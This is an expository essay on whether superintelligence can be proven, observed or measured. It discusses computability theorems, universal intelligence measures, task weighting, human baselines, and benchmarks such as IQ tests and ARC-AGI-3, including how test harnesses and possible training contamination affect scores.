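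Formal verification had also spread well beyond railways by then. CSER mentions proofs that an operating system is correctly implemented. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core that controls everything else), whose developers spent about 20 person-years proving that its code does what its specification requires. Researchers have also proved that CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, preserves the behavior of every program that follows the rules of C, which nobody could establish by testing the programs one by one.

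Such proofs get around infeasibility, but they don't bring a proof of superintelligence much closer. Correct translation has an exact definition, unlike "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Programmers also write a compiler line by line and know what each part is for, whereas a neural network consists largely of numbers, often billions of them, set by training. Builders can make the software around the network easy to verify, but it is much less certain that they can do the same for the network's general ability and still have a very capable machine.

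### What observation can confirm

Without a proof, people have to rely on what they see a machine do. Observation can confirm some properties, such as "solves all 300 problems on this list". If a program has this property, an observer who runs it on each problem will eventually see it solve them all, and its behavior on other problems can't change that result.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem, a standard result in computability theory, makes this precise. It applies to any behavioural property that is semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm can confirm every program that has it. A program has such a property if and only if some finite list of its inputs and outputs guarantees the property, whatever the program does on other inputs. Conversely, a behavioural property that meets this condition is semi-decidable if an algorithm can generate all the finite lists that guarantee it.

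The proof reuses the late-failing program from the case of a fixed time limit. Suppose a program F has the property, but every program that gives only finitely many of F's answers lacks it. For any program T and input x, let N be a program that, when asked a question, first runs T on x for as many steps as the question has symbols. If T halts within those steps, N runs forever. Otherwise, N answers as F would. If T never halts on x, N behaves like F and has the property. If T does halt, N answers only finitely many questions and lacks the property. An algorithm that could confirm the property for every program that has it could therefore also confirm every case in which T runs forever, which is impossible. A similar construction shows that a program cannot lose the property by answering more questions.

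"Surpasses every human on every possible question" fails this condition because, after any finite number of brilliant answers, infinitely many questions remain, and the machine might do badly on one of them. The opposite verdict also fails if there is no time limit. A program that never outputs anything is not superintelligent, but an observer who has seen no output so far can't tell it from a very slow superintelligence that hasn't answered yet.

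One late or poor answer refutes the claim that a machine can answer every question well within a time limit, but no number of good answers can prove it. A single success, however, can prove a claim about a particular achievement. For example, the 192-state machine came with a new result in set theory, that two theories are equally strong in a certain sense. GPT-6 Astra had the informal idea, and Claude turned it into code for the proof checker Lean. Once Lean accepts such a proof, later blunders by either model cannot change the fact that they found it. A failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence of inability, because the model might have succeeded with more time or a different request.

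People could therefore recognise superintelligence by a finite set of achievements, if they agreed to define it that way. The theorem only means that they cannot confirm a claim about infinitely many questions by checking a machine's answers to some of them.

### Accepting a small error rate

The theorems so far all concern methods that are never wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that people who judge whether a machine is harmful will, at best, have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". That rate could refer to a share of all programs or a share of the questions that one machine might face.

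In theory, a checker can have a very low error rate when errors are measured as a share of all programs. If every program has a weight and the weights add up to 1, some finite list of programs accounts for at least 99.9% of the total. A table with the correct verdict for each program on that list exists, and a checker that uses it errs on at most 0.1% of the total weight. A longer table would lower that further. But somebody would have to find the verdicts first, and a low average error across all programs gives little assurance about a particular machine that is not in the table.

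A checker can also avoid errors by sometimes giving no verdict. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe programs that classify a Turing machine as halting, not halting or unknown. In the proof for five states, general methods of this kind settled all but 13 machines, or about one in 14 million. The share will differ for other collections of programs, and even a very short program, such as Antihydra, can be left as unknown.

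Allowing the machine to fail on a small share of questions makes a bigger difference. Suppose an examiner draws 3,000 questions at random and the machine does better than every human rival on all of them. A machine that fell short on one question in a thousand would manage this only about 5% of the time, so the examiner can be fairly confident that the machine's true failure rate is below one in a thousand. The total of 10^4699 possible inputs no longer matters, because the reliability of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the collection it comes from.

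A failure rate of one in a thousand could be disastrous in a machine that can kill people, which is why Alfonseca and colleagues worry about even small errors. That rate matters much less for deciding whether a machine is superintelligent, since Bostrom's definition allows some exceptions. But almost all of the 10^4699 possible inputs are gibberish, so the examiner would have to sample from a narrower collection of questions, and the result would hold only for that collection.

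## Ranking minds when the result depends on the choice of tasks

Somebody has to choose the collection of questions that an examiner samples from. When the examiner is comparing two minds, that choice can determine which one scores higher.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a machine scores 0.9 on mathematics and 0.3 on physical tasks such as folding laundry, while a person scores 0.5 and 0.8. If mathematics carries 80% of the weight, the machine's average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and the person's is 0.56. If mathematics carries 20%, the machine's average is 0.42 and the person's is 0.74, so the ranking reverses even though neither's abilities have changed. The machine leads whenever mathematics has more than five ninths (about 56%) of the weight, and further testing cannot determine whether mathematics should have that much.

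The ranking also depends on the method of scoring. With equal weights, the person leads by 0.65 to 0.60. An examiner who wants to reward excellence could square each score before averaging, which would put the machine ahead by 0.45 to 0.445. Squaring preserves who is better at mathematics and who is better at laundry, but it changes the sizes of the gaps, which determine who has the higher average.

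### When every weighting agrees

Some comparisons don't depend on how the scores are weighted or scaled. If the machine's physical score rose to 0.85, it would be ahead on both kinds of task, and therefore ahead under every weighting, even if the scores were squared. In such a case, one mind dominates the other. But if the person is still better at even one task, an examiner can reverse the result by putting nearly all the weight on that task.

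Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires dominance over every human, and Bostrom's definition comes close. Such definitions avoid weighing mathematics against laundry, but the result still depends on the list of domains. A machine that leads in "physical tasks" as a whole may trail in one of them if the examiner splits the category into ten. Lengthening the list this way can end a machine's dominance but can't create it. Bostrom's "practically every" also reintroduces weighting, because dismissing a domain as too minor to matter amounts to giving it a small weight.

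Even when neither the machine nor the person dominates, an examiner can report which weightings favour the machine. If its physical score rose from 0.3 to 0.6, mathematics would need only a third of the weight, instead of 56%, for the machine to match the person. That is progress relative to the person, whatever weights one prefers.

### Counting every problem equally

Giving every possible problem the same weight may seem fairest because it avoids choosing tasks, but it also gives every learner the same average score on questions it hasn't seen. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a simple version for prediction. With n questions and k possible answers to each, there are k^n ways to assign answers. A learner sees the answers to m of the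 questions and has to predict the rest. Of all the assignments, k^(n−m) fit what the learner has seen, and each possible answer to a remaining question is correct in exactly 1/k of those. If all assignments are equally likely, any prediction therefore has a 1/k chance of being correct.

Four yes-or-no questions, for example, have 16 possible sets of answers. A learner who has seen three answers is left with two possible sets, one in which the fourth answer is "yes" and one in which it is "no". If all 16 sets count equally, the first three answers don't help predict the fourth, and every method of guessing is right half the time. A superintelligence would therefore score the same as a person or a coin toss.

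Some researchers use these theorems to argue against general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites them in support of specialised systems, and calls the things humans are naturally drawn to "a mere sliver of universal generality". Majumdar uses them to reject the definition of AGI as the ability to learn any task from data.

The usual reply is that the world doesn't give every possible problem equal weight. Almost all possible problems have no pattern to find. A hundred yes-or-no answers have 2^100 possible combinations, and fewer than one in a thousand of these can be described in less than 90 bits, because there are fewer than 2^90 descriptions that short. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence can only be applied to worlds with some regularities, since a completely random world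 offers nothing to learn. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes a similar objection to a version of the theorem whose worst case is a uniform distribution of inputs, which real data are unlikely to follow.

This reply is partly convincing. People and machines learn from experience, so the problems they meet cannot be drawn uniformly from all possible problems. But worlds can be regular in many ways, and a mind that does well in one world may not do well in another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* says that "the theory provides no guidance" on which non-uniform weights to use.

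### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt to find weights that don't favour any species or culture. It starts with the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this into a formula.

Their setting is a series of exchanges in which an agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Nearly any game, test or problem can fit this format with some imagination.

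The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. This set contains all environments that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance, as long as the total reward they pay out never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to some chosen universal machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The agent itself can be anything that picks actions in light of what has happened so far, even a person pressing buttons.

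Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit of description halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about a billionth. There are infinitely many environments, but their weights add up to at most 1 because of Kraft's inequality, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* proves with a picture. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another. Each program corresponds to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that program. For a program of length l, these numbers form an interval of length 2^(−l). No two intervals overlap, so their total length is at most 1.

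Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter's weighting rewards agents that would answer 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A test that rewards a preference for simplicity cannot show that the preference is justified.

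The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A crude program that remembers which actions were rewarded scores higher, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Hutter, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it.

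Researchers still use this scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include Legg and Hutter, presents a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI". It informally describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans, which is a higher standard than Bostrom's comparison with an individual brain. The formula contains no threshold for superintelligence.

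It is also unclear where people would fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. A related experiment suggests that they might not. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and programs in small artificial environments with three to nine states. The people did no better than a basic learning program that keeps a table of expected rewards. Legg and Veness suspect that the simple random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than people. If so, the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare at holding a job or running a household, which is closer to what most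 people mean when they ask whether a machine is more intelligent than they are.

### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

No algorithm can compute K for every input. The proof is based on Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase has nineteen syllables, so it seems to describe a number that cannot be described in twenty syllables or less.

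The paradox becomes a proof when we replace phrases with programs. Suppose some program could compute K for any string of symbols. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. This second program consists of the first one plus a few lines, so it might be 50,000 bits long. Yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print. (If the first program were longer than a million bits, we could use a billion or a trillion instead, since writing a bigger number takes only a few more bits.) This contradiction means no program can compute K.

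*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty of computing K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to the halting problem. Anyone looking for that program can run all the short ones, but some will still be running when the search stops, and one of those might print the string if left to run longer. People can therefore find upper limits on K, but they have no general way to confirm that they have reached the true value.

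Legg and Veness avoid computing K by generating programs at random, choosing each bit as if by coin toss until the program is complete. A particular program of length l then appears with probability 2^(−l), so short programs appear more often and the sample already has roughly the right weights. The examiner uses each program as an environment, runs the agent in it and averages the rewards over many programs.

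Some randomly generated programs never halt, so Legg and Veness discarded the roughly 10% that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also let a coin toss decide whether to reverse all the rewards in an environment, so that an agent acting at random averages zero. For most agents they sampled 10,000 programs. When agents had 100,000 rounds to learn in each environment, the ranking matched expectations. A program designed to approximate AIXI came first, followed by several standard learning programs in order of sophistication. With fewer rounds, the approximation of AIXI no longer came first because it learned slowly. The ranking therefore depended on how much time the agents had, even with the environments and weights fixed.

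These experiments suggest that uncomputability isn't the main obstacle to ranking minds. The estimate leaves out slow environments, but a higher step limit would include more of them, and a larger sample makes the average more accurate. An examiner can run two agents on the same sample of programs, as Legg and Veness recommend, so that neither gets an easier set by chance.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

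The more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine. An environment that takes a short program on one machine may take a long one on another, just as a task may take one line in one programming language and a page in another. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so K can increase by at most the length of the interpreter. Mathematicians can often ignore this constant, but in Legg and Hutter's formula it appears in an exponent. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

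Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Legg and Veness made several small changes to their reference machine and got similar results, but noted that they had tried only one basic design.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then proved how large the effect can be. They use an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", where the agent receives the maximum reward forever, and another leads to "hell", where it receives nothing. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, and all environments share the remaining 0.1% in their original proportions. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new weighting is as universal as the old one. But an agent now scores above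 0.999 if its first action leads to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell, whatever it would do afterwards.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, the most intelligent agent on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another that makes its first action a bad one. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it nearly the highest possible score.

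The same approach can reverse the order of almost any pair of agents. If two agents would act differently in some situation that both can reach, we can design an environment that leads them there, then rewards one agent's action and punishes the other's. When this environment has nearly all the weight, the rewarded agent ranks higher, and swapping the rewards reverses the order.

Leike and Hutter use environments of this kind to prove that every agent is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, which means that no other agent does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. A machine can satisfy Good's definition only because his list is limited to the intellectual activities of people and excludes environments designed to punish that machine.

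Leike and Hutter concede that such reference machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They describe how Markus Müller looked for a stable set of weights over all universal machines, based on how easily the machines simulate one another, and found that none exists. Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This excludes little, because in the example of heaven and hell the original programs need to be only about ten bits longer (2^(−10) is roughly 0.001). It also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

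A better objection is that the agents had no chance to practise. Legg and Veness hold that a very powerful agent would score well on any reference machine if it could first train on sample environments. In the example, nearly every sample would be the environment with heaven and hell, and a competent agent would learn which action to take after one or two tries. This objection weakens the result as an argument about superintelligence, but it applies less to existing machines and people, because Legg and Veness accept that the reference machine matters for more limited agents.

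A high universal score may also not be what people want from a machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth. Google's driving system would be a much better choice, even though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) drops the aim of a culturally neutral reference machine and uses language models instead, so a pattern counts as simple if a short and likely phrase describes it. The test asks for the next terms in a sequence such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, which the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" describes. The difficulty of a problem is the number of bits needed to encode the phrase, given the terms already shown, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs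 to carry it out. This measure, based on the computer scientist Leonid Levin's version of complexity, is computable because it counts running time. Ten more bits correspond to a search about a thousand times as long.

Hernández-Orallo rejects sequences that have two similarly simple continuations. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if the nth letter appears n times, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Among twelve language models, performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The scale therefore seems to measure something real, but only for one kind of task and relative to human culture. Legg and Hutter had criticised an earlier version of the test, from 1998, because the test taker only has to predict, not act or explore.

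### General intelligence relative to four choices

Majumdar defines general intelligence only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution of weights over them, a method of scoring and a budget of resources. To qualify, an agent must meet nine conditions. The most basic is breadth, which requires the agent to pass all but a small share of the tasks, by weight. Others require it to adapt quickly to a new task, benefit from earlier ones and combine skills.

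Majumdar's relativity theorem states that an agent can qualify under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. The proof puts all the weight either on a task the agent does well or on one it does badly. It doesn't show that the agent meets the other eight conditions in the favourable case. An easy fix is to start with an agent that qualifies under some distribution and fails at least one task. With that change, the theorem is correct and generalises the example of mathematics and laundry.

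Some claims about general ability can still be made without weights. Majumdar also proves that if an examiner may choose any weights over a finite set of tasks, the lowest average an agent can get is its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that no threshold for average performance can define general intelligence independently of the weights. But the same result provides such a definition, because an agent exceeds the threshold under all weightings if it exceeds it on every task. This worst-case standard is well defined, though Majumdar rejects it as too demanding.

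A related theorem shows that an agent can lose its general intelligence when the task weights change, but the theorem requires a shift larger than the share of failures that the definition allows. Majumdar describes general intelligence as fragile because "arbitrarily small" shifts can remove it, but this is true only of an agent already at the limit. If an agent may fail on 5% of tasks by weight and actually fails on 1%, a little over 4% of the total weight would have to move onto tasks it fails before it stopped qualifying.

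### Whether anyone can certify it

Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can certify general intelligence without errors. Majumdar answers Fox's objection by considering only agents that stay within the budget. A further problem is that the program N in the proof of Rice's theorem may exceed this budget. If we cut N off when the budget runs out, its behaviour depends only on whether the program T inside it halts by then, which anyone can check by running T until then.

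Majumdar's theorem is false as stated for a finite set of tasks. Suppose there are a thousand tasks with a limit of one hour each, and the scores and weights are computable. An examiner can run the agent on every task in at most a thousand hours, add up the weights of the tasks it fails and compare the total with the allowed share. If the agent makes random choices, the examiner can work through all the choices possible within the limit. This may be infeasible, but the question is still decidable. The same method settles the other conditions if they also involve only finitely many goals, tools and variations of tasks. If the set of tasks is infinite but the weights are computable, the only case that may be undecidable is when the total exactly equals the allowed share, as with averages.

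Another theorem covers examiners who can only watch the agent on a random sample of tasks. Majumdar claims that for any sample size and any rule for reaching a verdict, there are two distributions that the rule cannot tell apart better than chance, one under which the agent qualifies and one under which it doesn't. That is, the probabilities of a correct verdict in the two cases add up to no more than 1.

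The two distributions in the proof don't support this. Majumdar starts with a distribution under which the agent qualifies, then moves more than the allowed share of the weight onto a task that the agent fails. If the limit is 5% and the new task gets 6%, a sample of 100 tasks from the new distribution will include that task at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.94^100, or about 99.8%. If the agent never fails under the original distribution, an examiner who rejects it after a single failure will be right every time under that distribution and about 99.8% of the time under the new one, so the two probabilities add up to almost 2.

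A slightly weaker version of the theorem does hold, but it needs distributions on either side of the limit. Suppose the agent fails on exactly 5% of tasks under one distribution and 5.001% under the other, and the two are otherwise the same. In a sample of 100 tasks, the chance of drawing even one from the part that differs is at most 0.1%, so no rule can do noticeably better than guessing. With a larger sample, a closer pair causes the same problem.

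Most examiners don't need to tell a 5% failure rate from a 5.001% one. If they want to distinguish agents that fail on at most 4% of tasks from those that fail on at least 6%, they can draw 4,000 tasks at random and reject any agent that fails more than 200 of them. They will be wrong less than 1% of the time. This works for any distribution from which they can draw tasks, even if they don't know each task's probability. But the tasks have to come from the distribution that the claim is about, and people who call a machine more intelligent than humans seldom specify one.

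## Tests that compare machines with people

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks and their weights, an examiner still has to decide which people to test, how to give them and the machine comparable conditions, and how to put their results on a common scale. Each decision can change the conclusion about whether the machine is more intelligent than people.

### Which people to compare with

"Human level" can refer to a typical adult, an expert, the best person alive or everyone together. Good and Bostrom compared superintelligence with the best individuals, while Genewein and colleagues compared it with large organisations.

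A group of people can solve many more puzzles than any one of its members. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online tried each visual puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one person found the answer. A group could get this result even if each person had only a 40% chance of solving any given puzzle. If those chances were independent, all ten people would fail on only 0.6^10 of the puzzles, or about 0.6%. A machine that solved 80% would then do better than each person but worse than the ten combined.

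Experts set a high standard for machines, but researchers rarely test many of them. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers tend to test whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They cite a review that found small samples, different questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty. A small sample alone can make a comparison inconclusive. If 14 of 20 experts answer a question correctly, the true rate among such experts could plausibly be from 48% to 86%, so a model that is right 80% of the time could be better or worse than they are.

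### Scales that rank and scales that measure gaps

To show that a machine surpasses people, an examiner only needs to rank them. To show that it far surpasses them, the examiner must also measure the gap. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several types of scale in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense.

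Percentiles only rank performance, so a machine that is slightly better than the best human and one that is vastly better both rank above 100% of people.

When a test averages ordinal grades, its ranking of machines can depend entirely on the numbers chosen to represent the grades. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting what AI systems achieve, grades a machine 0, 0.5 or 1 in four cognitive domains and in sensory and motor ability, on a scale it describes as ordinal. The average cognitive grade counts for half the total, and sensory and motor ability for the other half. A machine with the middle grade in everything scores 0.5, and so does one with top cognitive grades and no sensory or motor ability. But an ordinal scale only places the middle grade somewhere between the other two, so it could also be written as 0.4 or 0.6. With 0.4, the machine with top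 cognitive grades would rank higher, and with 0.6, the other machine would.

### Tests made for people

The imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, now known as the Turing test, does not measure intelligence on a scale. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe how a judge questions a person and a machine by teletype, knowing that there is one of each, while the machine tries to pass for the person. The judge can ask about anything, so the game covers a wide range of abilities. But the best a machine can do is seem human. To pass, a superintelligence would have to make mistakes on purpose, since a judge who received a flawless proof within a second would know that a machine wrote it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the Turing test a test of humanity rather than intelligence.

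In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe showed that a simple program could get a normal score on IQ tests. The program had about 960 lines of code and was a third-year undergraduate project. It looked for keywords to identify the type of question. For number series, it tried a few standard patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount. It searched a word list to find letters that complete one word and start another. It couldn't handle pictures, directions or odd-one-out questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the marks that random guessing would earn on average. They also had to rewrite most questions in a format the program could read.

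The program's average IQ across twelve tests was 96.27, close to the human average of 100. It averaged 105.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, including 112.5 on one of them, but scored only 59 and 60 on two tests from other publishers. It did well on mathematics and patterns but badly on general knowledge and language.

Few people would call this program about as intelligent as an average adult, although it passed tests that psychologists had refined for a century. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain that IQ tests assume many things that almost all people share. People who are good at continuing number series also tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning, so a few questions can indicate many abilities. That correlation need not hold for machines. A programmer can write a program that only continues number series, or one that gets the hard questions right and the easy ones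 wrong. No one can work out the equivalent correlation for machines, because there is no natural population of machines to sample.

An examiner could instead pick only the IQ questions that machines fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such a test separates people from current machines, but it measures intelligence poorly, and the examiner has to replace it whenever machines improve.

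### Giving both the same unfamiliar test

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) describes a test intended to favour neither side, based on the idea behind Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Each of its seven environments has three to nine cells, and the player moves between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, also move around in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively, and the player has to work out which is which. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and random play averages 0.

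The human players were twenty PhD students and staff from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given them a hint. The test compared them with Q-learning, a basic learning program. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, and the effect was stronger for the program.

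Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent and that the test was probably not general enough. They mainly blamed the test's weights, which favour very simple patterns and leave little room for building on earlier knowledge or dealing with others. The conditions also weren't quite equal, because the researchers chose the program's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar environments, whereas the people had no practice.

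Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on already knowing which is more intelligent, the program or the people. Researchers can reject a test on which a simple program scores as well as people because nobody doubts that people are more intelligent. They can't check a test this way when the order is in dispute. If a much more capable machine scored as well as people, some would conclude that the machine had caught up and others that the test was bad.

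### ARC-AGI-3

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how good it is at any particular task. By this standard, someone who picks up a card game in ten minutes may be more intelligent than a program that plays it better after a million practice games. He introduced the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with this proposal. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

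The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has replaced the test twice as models improved. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 scored 53% on the first version in May 2025 but 3% on the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third, which consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. When the foundation launched this version in March 2026, it reported that humans could solve all the games and that the leading AI models scored below 1%.

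These two figures measure different things. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the 100% means that at least two of them completed it, because the foundation kept only games that met this threshold. Six or more people completed many of the games.

The models' score measures efficiency. On each level, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, taking five times as many actions as the baseline, would score 0.04 ÷ 15, or about 0.3%.

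Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%, but under this formula it could still have made some progress in most games. A typical person would probably also have scored well below 100%, since many testers failed to finish. People were clearly far ahead at launch, but "100% against 1%" exaggerates the gap.

The choice of games also favoured people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Such a test is a sensible way to find out what machines still lack, which is the foundation's stated purpose. But like the CAPTCHA, it provides little evidence of whether people or machines are better overall, because it leaves out anything that machines do well and people do badly.

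The models' scores rose within months, partly because of changes in the software that connects a model to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with two settings switched on. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed a long history to fit the model's input. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

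In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup. The same model scored 99.9% on OpenAI's own setup, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. It reached 100% with an adapted one, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

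Most of the rise to 62.7% seems to reflect a better model, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored low on the official setup in July. The remaining 37 points come from the setup, since the model was the same. Whether those points should count depends on what the setup adds. The foundation had warned at launch that researchers can build their own knowledge of the games into a setup. For example, software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game but left it at 0% in another. Letting a model remember its own reasoning adds no such knowledge, and it removes a handicap that no human tester had, since people remember why they made their last move. If an adapted setup contains nothing about the games, its score is the fairer comparison with people.

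GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup cost $26,000 for 55 games, or about $470 a game. The human testers cost at most about $21 a game, since they received $115 to $140 a session plus $5 for each game they solved, and got through about nine games a session. This difference doesn't affect the score, which counts only moves in the game and not the reasoning behind them.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. Marcus calls the results impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. A game with a definite way to win is a narrow test, so the low scores in March were equally narrow evidence that machines lacked general intelligence. Still, ARC-AGI-3 is no longer an example of something people can do and machines can't.

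A high score on such a test could also come from practice. The foundation suspects this happened with the two earlier versions. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number codes for colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The human testers were seeing the tasks for the first time, but an examiner can't easily be sure that the same is true of a model.

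### Definitions that come with a score

Another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and grade a machine on each. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from people's test results, and weight them equally. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

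The total combines very uneven scores. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed alone and still be unable to retain anything new from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total would be zero. The choice between the two averages depends on whether a mind without long-term memory is about half as capable as a person or not comparable at all.

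A list of abilities that comes from outside AI still has some value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a system fails. The paper also notes that the definition leaves open whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when prompted.

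However, the ten abilities, like IQ tests, are based on evidence about how abilities go together in people. They do not always go together in machines, since a machine can do mathematics perfectly and have no long-term memory. The score also stops at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult, so a machine that just reached this level in all ten abilities would get the same score as one that far surpassed every human in all of them.

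Romero and colleagues, whose group includes Hernández-Orallo, want scales that refer to the whole world's population instead of educated adults. They measure the difficulty of a question by the share of people, p, who would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has a difficulty of 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has a difficulty of 3. Each additional point of difficulty divides the number of people who can answer by ten, so a one-point gap means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

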